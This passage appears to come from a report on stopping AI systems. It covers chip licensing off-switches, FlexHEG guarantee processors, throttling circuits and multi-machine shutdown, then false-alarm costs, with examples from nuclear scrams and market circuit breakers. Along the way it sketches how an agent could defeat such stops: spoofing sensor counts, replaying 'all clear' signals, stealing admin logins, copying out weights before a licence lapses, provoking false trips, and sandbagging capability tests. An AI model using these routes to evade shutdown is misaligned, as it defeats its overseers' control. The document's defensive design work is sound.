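3. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function, and the chip's computations fail.

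The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so restarting it doesn't get around the stop. An old licence doesn't help either, because it works only if its nonce matches the new one. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 × 10¹² licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 10⁻²⁶.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

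To use a chip locked by Petrie's design, an attacker has to defeat nearly all the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control. This reverses the attacker's usual advantage in security, which is needing to succeed only once. If an attacker has a 99% chance of bypassing any one block, the chance of bypassing all of 1,000 blocks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

That calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A flaw in the signature scheme would open every block at once, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip. In one design, which uses no cryptography, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each monthly licence has to contain 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. After five years and roughly 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret. To forge a licence, the eavesdropper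 would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits. That takes roughly 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year if the block enforces a one-second delay between attempts.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) doubts that the blocks can stay so small, comparing them with the chips in smartcards and payment terminals, where protection against attackers who measure power use or disturb the voltage takes up considerable space. With those defences, 40,000 transistors per block looks tight. Doubling the size would still use only 1% of the H100, so the objection affects the size estimate more than the feasibility of the idea.

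Petrie designed the off-switch to resist human attackers, such as a covert project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock smuggled chips. Each block is a dead man's switch that triggers when it lacks a valid licence. The block does not monitor what the AI is doing, so an authoriser who wants to stop a dangerous agent has to learn of the danger some other way and then withhold the next licence. The paper does not address who should grant the licences.

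This makes the stop slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt legitimate work. In the earlier example, a terabyte of weights took 22 hours to copy out over a 100-megabit link. A thief who started just after a 24-hour licence arrived would have all the weights before it expired. Hourly licences would limit the loss to about 45 gigabytes, but any network outage longer than an hour would halt the chips.

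A version in firmware, the low-level software built into a device, could arrive sooner. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. But firmware puts the check in one place, so a skilled attacker has fewer things to defeat.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

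Licences control only whether a chip runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called FlexHEG that can also control what the chip computes. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way in or out, so it can record what the chip does and enforce rules about it.

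One such rule could limit how many operations go into training a model. A single chip can't enforce this, because if a training run of 10²⁵ operations is spread evenly over 10,000 chips, each chip performs only 10²¹, which looks unremarkable. The guarantee processors therefore send each other authenticated messages and add up their counts. They can then confirm that a model stayed under the limit without revealing the exact number, which matters to rival states that want proof of compliance but don't want to give away technical details.

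Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also consider a rule that halts training if a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. The sealed processor could enforce this rule, but a model might deliberately do badly, and they call making tests robust against this "a very difficult open problem". A limit on operations avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the model answers.

FlexHEG has two further stops. First, the guarantee processor can block the chip if the owner fails to install a firmware update on time, for example every three months. Installing the update lets the chip run again. Second, if sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign claims. Owners can also choose to have the device respond by blowing many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which permanently disables the chip.

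Blowing the fuses permanently disables the chip rather than suspending it, so a faulty tamper sensor would leave the owner with an unusable chip. The design keeps tamper detection fully separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger it remotely. Without this separation, one software flaw or stolen password might let an attacker destroy thousands of chips.

The enclosure is the hardest part to get right. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that inspectors can check the guarantee processor's firmware and logical design after the fact, but that physical defences are much harder to verify formally and existing ones may be insufficient. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore calls for a guarantee processor that can withstand attacks that get through the enclosure. Ansari adds that one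 sealed processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks but is also a single point of failure. Ansari also notes that nobody has yet shown how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip.

### Throttling the chip

Shutting down a whole chip also stops everyone else's work on it. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that slow AI work in steps while other programs continue nearly as before. They argue that this helps when nobody can clearly classify a threat, because the operator can slow a suspicious system a little instead of choosing between full speed and a halt.

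Their circuits limit the chip's memory system. Arithmetic units spend much of their time idle until data arrives, so restricting the supply slows them without changing the units themselves. The L2 cache on the chip holds recently used data for all its cores. Shared memory is a smaller, faster store inside each core.

The effect depends on what the language model is doing. During prefill, it reads the prompt, processing many words in parallel and reusing the same data many times. During decode, it writes the answer one fragment at a time and often has to wait for data from memory. Ma and colleagues simulated an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip, running the main computations of both phases. They cut one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level, or made the cache eight times slower to respond.

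| What the circuit restricts | Performance loss in prefill | Performance loss in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Response time of the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Data rate out of the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | 0 |

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and about 10,000 of them are a negligible addition to a chip with billions of transistors. Estimates for three complete models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, followed the same pattern.

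No single circuit slows both prefill and decode by 80%. Suppose a request normally takes 1 second of prefill and 9 seconds of decode. An 80% loss of performance makes a phase take five times as long. Shrinking the cache slows prefill this much and raises the total from 10 seconds to about 14, while slowing the cache's responses does the same to decode and raises the total to about 46. An operator who doesn't know what an agent will do next would have to apply both restrictions. Two restrictions together often slow the chip by less than their separate effects would suggest, because one bottleneck hides the other, though a few pairs reinforce each other.

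The circuits change level in a single clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. It took about 5,000 cycles after the deepest cut in access to shared memory and about 80,000 after the cache was shrunk. Performance settles more slowly when the cache shrinks because data already in the disabled part stays usable until new data replaces it. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 megahertz, these delays are about 3.5 and 57 microseconds, short enough for almost any purpose.

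Ma and colleagues also ran six programs unrelated to language models, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics. The memory restrictions slowed most of them far less than the AI work, but one simulation program that relies on shared memory also slowed considerably. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly all the programs, AI and non-AI alike.

The restrictions have no interface that software can reach. An AI that noticed the slowdown could try to rewrite its code to use less memory, but Ma and colleagues expect little benefit because the code they tested was already highly optimised. It could also switch to a smaller model, which they count as a success because a smaller model is less capable.

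These results come from a simulator, and nobody has yet built the circuits into a chip. The circuits would also slow only the accelerator. If an agent had already started uploading the weights from the host, the upload would continue at full speed. Throttling therefore has to be combined with limits on the host and the network.

Ma and colleagues leave the detection of dangerous behaviour to others, but they mention a classifier on the chip, which would need advances in interpretability, and a signal from a trusted outside authority as possible methods. Either would work with their circuits as long as the signal's route is as well protected as the throttle.

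### The path from sensor to actuator

For every design in this section, it matters that the agent can't alter the measurement that triggers the stop. Suppose an operator fits a relay to a network cable and sets it to open after 50 gigabytes of traffic, using a count from the host's operating system. The agent can't reach the relay, but if it has administrator rights, it can make the host report zero, and the relay never opens.

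A hardware actuator fed by a software sensor is only as trustworthy as the sensor and the path between them. The probability that the stop works when it should is

*P*(stop) = *P*(sensor registers the event) × *P*(signal arrives) × *P*(actuator acts),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With values of 90%, 99% and 99.99%, the stop works about 89.1% of the time. A perfect relay would still leave it at 89.1%, whereas raising the sensor to 99% would bring it to 98%. These are rates for accidental failures. An agent that wants to defeat the stop will look for the weakest element, so the sensor's rate under attack may be far lower than its rate in ordinary tests.

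Existing chips have suitable sensors, but in the wrong place for security. The H100 counts operations and memory accesses and measures power use. Ansari compares three ways to measure computation on a chip and considers reusing these counters the cheapest. It is also the least secure, because firmware interfaces expose the counters and engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist attackers.

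A counter in a separate device on the cable, wired directly to the relay, solves the sensor problem. The wire can still break or be cut, so safety engineers often make a lost signal trigger the stop. A spring opens the relay unless the counter supplies a steady current to hold it closed, so a cut wire halts the machine instead of disabling the protection.

A steady current is enough as an "all clear" signal on a short wire inside a locked cabinet. Over a network, an agent could record the "all clear" message and replay it indefinitely. The remedy, as in Petrie's licences, is to require each valid reply to include a signature on a fresh random number. The agent can still block the reply, but that only stops its own machine.

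People also need a way to change the limit, and an attacker may be able to use it too. According to NVIDIA, the software company ServiceNow passes its customers' policies for agents to OpenShell and Sentry, so that a customer can revoke an agent's access in software and hardware within seconds. But an agent that stole an administrator's login might be able to use the same channel to loosen a policy. One protection would be to let anyone with the right login tighten a limit remotely, but require a person to turn a key on the device to loosen it.

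### Stopping a system that runs on many machines

The devices described so far each protect one machine or one chip, but an agent may use dozens. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents, after several incidents in which models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. The agency also advises organisations to consider which networks and services an agent can reach, directly or indirectly, the technology news site DIGIT reports.

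Those two recommendations belong together, because an operator can't pull every plug without knowing where they are. For an agent built on a language model, a complete stop has to cut:

- the agent's access to every model it can use, including models from other providers for which it holds a password;
- the harness, any sub-agents it has started and any jobs it has scheduled for later;
- its logins, access tokens and payment methods, which would otherwise still work from another machine;
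- the network routes out of each machine it uses;
- any copies of the weights or the harness elsewhere.

An agent's indirect reach is easy to overlook. An agent without access to a company's payment system may still be able to email a payment request to another agent that has access. Stopping the first agent doesn't cancel the request, so the second may have to stop as well.

Cutting network routes and revoking logins first prevents the agent from spreading during the rest of the shutdown. The operator can then freeze the remaining processes with their memory intact, to restart or investigate them later.

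Sending a separate stop command to each machine becomes unreliable as the number of machines grows. If each of *N* machines independently fails to stop with probability *q*, the chance that all of them stop is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With 1,000 machines and a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 37%, so at least one machine would probably keep running.

If every copy of an agent has to reach its model through one gateway, closing the gateway stops them all from making further decisions. The gateway has to be very reliable, and no agent must be able to reach a model without going through it.

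A chip can also be designed to stop when it no longer receives regular permission to run. Petrie chose this design, a dead man's switch, because an "off" signal may never reach a chip that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet in an unknown location. The permission can't reach that chip either, so it stops.

### What operators can deploy now

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings vary widely among mechanisms that can stop a system.

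| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider suspends a customer's access to chips | Currently deployable |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG's verifiable claims about how chips are used | Requires research and development |
| Several parties must sign before a training run can start | Speculative |

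Suspending cloud access is already routine, but it does not affect chips the customer owns, and a customer can move to another provider. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest configuring large clusters to shut down automatically above a compute threshold, but they concede that some of their hardware mechanisms are not ready for use.

New chips also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that the necessary mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips. If full development had begun when Ansari's paper appeared, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034. Chips without the mechanisms would remain in use alongside the new ones for part of that time. Ansari warns that by then governments may no longer be able to require the mechanisms, because they can do so only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

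These ratings predate Sentry and the throttling circuits. Sentry runs on a processor already in production, so it would probably rate as deployable, at least in new NVIDIA systems. The throttling circuits reuse familiar components but must be built into a new generation of chips.

The timelines are also long because the hardware must withstand capable opponents. Ansari considers commercial firms, well-funded criminal or covert groups, and states, all of which may possess the chip. Even for states, Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with, since attacking thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. By contrast, an agent in its developer's own data centre may be very good at finding software flaws, but it can't open an enclosure or reconnect a cable unless it persuades a person to help.

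A developer that wants to contain its own agents can start with a byte counter in a separate box, wired to a relay that can cut the only network cable. This requires no new chip and no agreement between states. It would not stop a government from using smuggled chips, or protect anyone from a developer that chose to disconnect it.

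## What false alarms cost and how thresholds are set

A relay that no software can override stops a harmless agent as reliably as a dangerous one. Because nearly all of an agent's work is harmless, most stops will be false alarms even if the tripwire is very accurate. Designers have to decide how many false alarms they will accept for each dangerous event they catch.

### Why most trips are false alarms

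Suppose that one session in a million is dangerous, where a session is one agent's run at one task. The tripwire fires in 99% of dangerous sessions and in one of every 10,000 safe ones. Over 100 million sessions, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Tripwire fires | Tripwire does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **100 dangerous sessions** | 99 | 1 |
| **99,999,900 safe sessions** | 10,000 | 99,989,900 |

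Only 99 of the 10,099 trips, or about 1%, are real. In general, let *p* be the share of sessions that are dangerous, *d* the chance that the tripwire fires in a dangerous session and *f* the chance that it fires in a safe one. The probability that a trip is real is then

*P* = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Raising the detection rate *d* to 100% leaves *P*, the share of alarms that are real, at about 1%, because false alarms still far outnumber real ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate *f* to one in 100,000 raises *P* to about 9%. *P* also depends on where the tripwire operates. In a test that tempts agents to misbehave, perhaps one session in 1,000 is dangerous, and 91% of the original tripwire's alarms would be real.

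An alarm with only a 1% chance of being real is still informative, because it raises the probability of danger about ten-thousandfold. Whether a 1% chance justifies a stop depends on what is at stake.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Let *L* be the loss if a dangerous session continues and *C* the cost of stopping a safe one. After a trip, letting the session run costs *P* × *L* on average, and stopping it costs (1 − *P*) × *C*. Stopping is the better choice when

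*P* × *L* > (1 − *P*) × *C*, which is the same as *L*/*C* > (1 − *P*)/*P*.

With *P* at 0.98%, the right-hand side is 101, so the loss has to be about 100 times the cost of a wrong stop. Suppose a suspension idles 1,000 chips for six hours, and each chip rents for $3 an hour. The wrong stop costs $18,000, so stopping makes sense only if the loss would exceed about $1.8 million. The theft of a leading model's weights would probably cause a loss that large, while an agent that wastes a few thousand dollars of computing time would not. *L* should include only the loss that the stop prevents, so if half the damage occurs before the relay opens, the total damage has to be about 200 times the cost.

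The same reasoning helps to choose between thresholds. Suppose the tripwire above also has a looser setting, which misses 10% of dangerous sessions instead of 1% but causes only 10 false alarms per million sessions instead of 100. The average cost per million sessions, as a multiple of *C*, would be:

| Setting | If *L* = 500*C* | If *L* = 5,000*C* |
|---|---|---|
| No tripwire | 500 | 5,000 |
| Loose | 60 | 510 |
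| Tight | 105 | 150 |

The two settings are equally good when *L* is 1,000 times *C*. When *L* is between about 100 times and 1,000 times *C*, the tight setting is better than no tripwire, but the loose one is better than both.

Nobody has good figures for *p* or *L* in AI, but an operator can measure false alarms and calculate how much harm a threshold must prevent to justify them. At $18,000 each, 100 false alarms per million sessions cost $1.8 million, so the tight setting makes sense only if the operator expects it to prevent more than $1.8 million of harm over those sessions.

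### What a wrong stop costs

Of the harms a false alarm causes, lost work is the easiest to measure. An agent that can resume from saved notes loses only the work since its last save, but one that loses power during a long calculation may have to start again.

Stopping an action halfway can do more harm than losing the work. An agent that stops partway through a transfer may leave one account debited and the other not yet credited. Stock exchanges had a similar problem in March 2020, when sharp falls in share prices halted all US stock trading four times. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, counted about 5,000 options trades that came through after the halts, which the exchanges then cancelled. At the futures exchange CME, staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute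 later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those minutes, and CME did not cancel the trades.

A false alarm may also disrupt services that depend on the suspended system. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing a model could disrupt business processes overnight, and that a kill switch could cause economic harm if triggered too aggressively or without clear standards. Smaller firms are more exposed because many rely on the same few models. ITPro also cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, so a false alarm would be the first test of a shutdown for most of their organisations.

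Attackers can also set off a tripwire on purpose. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a customer's username can lock that customer out. Similarly, an attacker could get a company's agent suspended by asking it for enough large files to exceed its upload limit. The false-alarm rate in ordinary use does not measure this risk, because the attacker chooses when the tripwire fires. If false alarms lead operators to disable tripwires, the agent itself might also cause harmless trips to get one disabled.

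### Voting between sensors

Adding sensors can reduce false alarms without loosening the threshold. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in a fraction *f* of safe sessions, misses a fraction *m* of dangerous ones, and errs independently of the others.

If either of two sensors can stop the system, the system misses only when both sensors do, which has probability *m*². But a false alarm from either sensor stops it, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)². If both sensors must trigger to stop it, the probability of a false alarm falls to *f*², and the probability of a miss rises to 1 − (1 − *m*)².

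With three sensors and a rule that any two can stop the system, an error requires at least two of them to be wrong at once. For misses, the probability is

3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³ = 3*m*² − 2*m*³,

and the same formula with *f* gives the false alarms. If both rates are 1% per sensor, the four arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
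| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Engineers like two-of-three voting because it reduces both errors by a factor of about 34 and lets them take one sensor out for testing without leaving the system unprotected. Many reactors have four channels, any two of which can cause a trip.

Real sensors often fail together. Three counters from one factory may have the same fault, and a single power cut may disable all of them. The beta-factor model represents this by assuming that a fraction β of each sensor's failures affects every sensor at once. With β = 10% and *m* = 1%, the shared failures make up 0.1% and each sensor's separate failures 0.9%. The two-of-three miss rate is then approximately

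β*m* + 3[(1 − β)*m*]² = 0.1% + 0.024% ≈ 0.12%.

This is four times the rate for independent sensors, and shared failures account for four-fifths of it. Adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring the rate below 0.1%, because shared failures affect all of them at once. Reducing β to 2% would bring it to about 0.05%. Engineers reduce β by using sensors from different makers, on separate power supplies, that preferably measure different things. Three byte counters on one cable would all miss data that leaves over a forgotten wireless card, so an operator might combine a byte counter with a power meter and a log of connection attempts.

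The model describes accidental failures, but an agent trying to avoid the tripwire will look for something that defeats every sensor at once. β could therefore be close to 100% for the events that matter most.

Voting among sensors doesn't solve the problem of a low base rate either. If one session in a million is dangerous, three independent sensors with these error rates would still cause about 300 false alarms per million sessions. If the sensors shared some failures, they would cause nearly 1,240.

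### How often reactors trip

Nuclear power has decades of records on automatic stops. The US regulator, the NRC, calls any reactor trip a scram, whether automatic or started by an operator (*Operating Reactor Scram Trending*). NukeWorker's unofficial tally, *Operating Reactor Scrams*, lists 774 scrams at US plants since 2011, 460 of them automatic. In that tally, the annual number peaked at 69 in 2013 and has averaged 41 over the last five full years.

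The United States had 95 reactors under regular oversight in 2025, one of which had yet to restart, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. At 41 scrams a year across all of them, each reactor averages about one every 2.3 years. Few of these scrams prevented an accident, but many followed real faults such as a failed pump, so they aren't all false alarms in the strict sense.

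After a scram, a reactor takes about 11 days on average to return to full power, so 41 scrams a year lead to at most about 450 lost reactor-days, or 1.3% of the fleet's time. The industry can accept that because a melted core would cost far more than 100 times as much as two weeks of lost output, and other power stations can supply the grid in the meantime.

Nuclear regulators track emergency reactor shutdowns, called scrams. Under the thresholds in the NRC's *Performance Indicators*, a plant drops out of the best category if it has more than three unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation. The average is about 0.4, so operators have little reason to avoid a justified scram to protect the plant's record. A stricter limit might give them a reason to loosen the set points that trigger scrams.

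Even in nuclear regulation, some thresholds are not based on a calculation of risk. The NRC has a separate indicator for scrams with complications, but nobody could relate it numerically to the chance of core damage. Its threshold instead identifies plants that differ from the industry norm. AI operators could also compare their trip rates with an industry norm, but this would not help if the whole industry were careless.

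### Market thresholds that stopped fitting

Stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, closely resemble technical tripwires. The condition is a number that anyone can check, and the halt is automatic in most markets. Their history also shows how a reasonable threshold can become a bad one.

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. The MWCB Working Group describes how the thresholds then changed. The original trigger was a fall of 250 points, which was 12% of the index at the time. The breaker first tripped in October 1997, after a fall of 350 points. Share prices had risen so much by then that this was only 4.5% of the index, a percentage fall that had been matched or exceeded on 11 earlier days since 1945. When the fall reached about 7%, a second halt closed the market for the rest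 of the day. Officials concluded that neither halt had been justified, and in 1998 the exchanges raised the lowest threshold to 10%.

That setting wasn't sensitive enough for the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% within minutes and then rebounded without triggering the breaker. Even a larger fall couldn't have triggered a first-level halt, because the rules didn't allow one after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32. In 2012 the exchanges lowered the threshold to 7%, extended the hours when it applied and switched from the Dow to the broader S&P 500.

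South Korea kept its thresholds the same while its market became more volatile. When futures on the main share index move 5% and stay there for a minute, a "sidecar" suspends program trading (orders that computers place for many shares at once) for five minutes. Im writes in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (2026) that the rule dates from 2001 and by September 2026 had been triggered 49 times that year on the main market, compared with 26 times in all of 2008. Average daily volatility had risen from 1% to 2.88%, according to Money Today's *Sidecar (futures market circuit breaker) and circuit breaker triggered 83 times* (2026).

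Such a change can greatly alter how often a fixed threshold is crossed. If daily moves followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, a move of 5% or more in either direction would occur about once in 1.7 million days. With a standard deviation of 2.88%, it would occur about once in 12 days. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the actual difference is smaller, but a higher standard deviation still means more crossings.

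Im adds that the mechanism can't easily distinguish a real threat to the market from a passing imbalance. Good news can also trigger it. The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) reports that a sidecar stopped program trading on 24 November 2026 after shares rose 5.6% on Jensen Huang's return to the head of Nvidia.

A fixed upload limit for AI agents could cause more false alarms as their legitimate traffic grows. The limit could instead follow recent use, for example at five times last month's average. But a thief could then raise the limit gradually by uploading a little more each week. People should therefore review the threshold regularly instead of letting it adjust automatically.

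### The halts of March 2020 and January 2016

The US stock market's circuit breaker didn't trip between 1997 and early 2020. It then tripped four times in ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Each halt followed a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and lasted 15 minutes.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close, against the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
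| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

On 16 March, trading stopped one second after the market opened at 9:30. The halts went well mechanically. Trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

It is harder to tell whether the halts were correct stops or false alarms. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, because price swings subsided after each reopening. But the group's members run the exchanges or trade on them, and the swings might have subsided without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts increased volatility and trading costs just after reopening. It also found that they encouraged purchases of the hardest-hit stocks, and concluded that they helped to stabilise the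 market overall. In an MIT Sloan article, the finance professor Hui Chen sees "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them.

These experts had records of every trade and still disagreed about whether there had been any danger. An AI company investigating a trip may have the same difficulty, since it can't observe what the agent would have done next.

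China's breaker was a clearer failure. From 1 January 2016, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the breaker tripped at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and six minutes later the index's move reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January, trading halted at 9:42 a.m. and the market closed for the day at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. By the end of that day, shares had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since 31 December, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2016).

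China's regulator suspended the stock market circuit breaker after four trading days. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. Analysts in the same article called the thresholds too low and too close together. The thresholds were two percentage points apart, which left little room for prices to settle after the first halt. The US thresholds, 7% and 13%, are six points apart. Chen would set wider thresholds for China than for the United States because Chinese prices fluctuate more in normal times.

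### Whether traders rush to sell as a halt approaches

A known threshold may change how people behave near it. In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, traders who expect a trading halt sell early to avoid being unable to sell later, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the effect is strong, the circuit breaker itself helps cause halts, which were meant to be rare.

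*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the mechanism in more detail. During a halt, investors can't sell, whatever news arrives. As a halt becomes more likely, fewer of them want to own shares, and the price has to drop to attract buyers. In the model, volatility rises faster and faster as the threshold gets closer. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020, along with more trading and a greater likelihood of sharp falls. However, volatility tends to rise during a steep fall even in markets without a breaker, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to the breaker.

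*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) compares China's four days with a breaker to a control period without one, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt. It tests three signs of a magnet effect separately. As the index approached a threshold, a further fall did not become more likely and ordinary volatility did not rise. Sudden price jumps did become more likely, but only in the period with the breaker. Traders also wanted to trade more urgently, while the supply of offers from others stayed about the same. The comparison is a good one, though four days is a very small sample.

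Evidence against a pull towards the threshold comes mostly from March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group points out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that on the four halt days it fell further after reopening but never reached 13%. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because one near miss can't rule out such a pull, and three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, when traders had little time to rush.

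Earlier research is just as divided. Jian and colleagues list studies on both sides, most of them about price limits on single stocks because market-wide halts are so rare. The effect seems most plausible where an ordinary bad day can reach the threshold, as it could in China. Chen's results for the US thresholds conflict with those of the exchanges, and four halts are too few to decide between them.

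The mechanism could also affect AI agents. A user who can see that an agent has used 90% of its daily upload allowance has a reason to send the rest of the files at once, before a suspension. An agent that knows the limit might do the same. Hiding the limit removes that incentive, but honest users then can't plan around it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, suggests changing the trigger instead. It calculates that a halt triggered by volatility would attract prices less than one triggered by the price level.

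### How false alarms wear a safeguard down

A false alarm continues to do harm after the system restarts, because people learn from it. Suppose 1% of trips are real, as in the first example. A reviewer who has investigated 100 trips then has a 37% chance of never having seen a real one, and has good reason to expect the next trip to be false too.

Hospitals have studied this problem, known as alarm fatigue, more than most industries. In 2013 Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed each day. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that the team checked, 89% were false. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between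 January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Common causes included alarms that staff had turned off or set wrongly.

James Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995, from laboratory experiments, that most people respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved true, so they ignore most alarms from a device that is usually wrong. This may be sensible for a minor fault, but it is a bad policy when missing a real problem is thousands of times worse than responding to a false alarm.

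People sometimes respond to false alarms by disconnecting the alarm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically. He said the sensors still worked, but managers hadn't wanted false alarms to wake the crew at night.

A tripwire is less exposed to alarm fatigue than a warning bell, since it stops the system whether or not anyone is paying attention. The danger is that people may then reset it without looking for the cause, raise the threshold or remove the device. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that containment might be usable only up to a point, after which an AI researcher would break something essential to security to get around a restriction. They recommended that container developers work with AI researchers, test their tools for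 compatibility and keep configuration simple. These steps can help prevent false alarms before anyone adjusts a threshold.

US exchanges had good reasons to raise their thresholds after the false alarm in 1997, but they were reacting to the error they had just seen and raised them too far, as the 2010 flash crash showed. False alarms are frequent and visible, while misses are rare, so operators will usually face pressure to loosen a threshold. Requiring a written estimate of how many more misses a looser threshold will allow would help to correct for this.

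### Making wrong stops cheaper

Operators can also accept the false alarms and make each one less disruptive with a graded response, which starts with a mild measure and goes further only if the evidence gets stronger. Suppose that fully suspending an agent costs *C*, and that cutting its network link costs a tenth as much and prevents 80% of the possible loss, *L*. With odds of 100 to 1 against danger, cutting the link is worthwhile once *L* exceeds 100 × 0.1/0.8 = 12.5 times *C*. Suspending the agent as well would prevent only the remaining 20%, for the other nine-tenths of the cost, so it is worthwhile only when *L* exceeds 100 × 0.9/0.2 = 450 times *C*. Between those values, cutting the link alone is the best response.

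A household circuit breaker trips sooner under a larger overload because its bimetal strip bends faster as the current rises (*Thermal-magnetic circuit breakers*, Machine Design, 2006). An upload limit could work similarly, stopping a huge transfer immediately but allowing a small excess for a few minutes. Circuits that throttle a chip, rather than shutting it off, are another intermediate step.

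South Korea's experience shows the limits of graded responses. If the index keeps falling after a sidecar, full halts follow at 8% and 15%, and trading ends for the day at 20%. By 29 July 2026, the two Korean markets together had recorded 70 sidecars and 13 full halts that year, compared with 16 full halts in all earlier years. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that on both 28 and 29 July the market kept falling after a sidecar until a full halt followed, 97 minutes later on the 29th. Critics say that orders pile up during the pause and flood in afterwards, and that investors hurry to trade before it begins.

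Most sidecars did not lead to a full halt, however. Some stopped rallies, and the counts can't show whether the pauses helped. An economist quoted by Lee blames the falls on earlier overheating, not on the mechanism. The United States had its own sidecar from 1988 but dropped it in 1999, after its regulator found that trading halts could interfere with price setting. Hong Kong's gentler version lets a stock keep trading for five minutes within a fixed price band.

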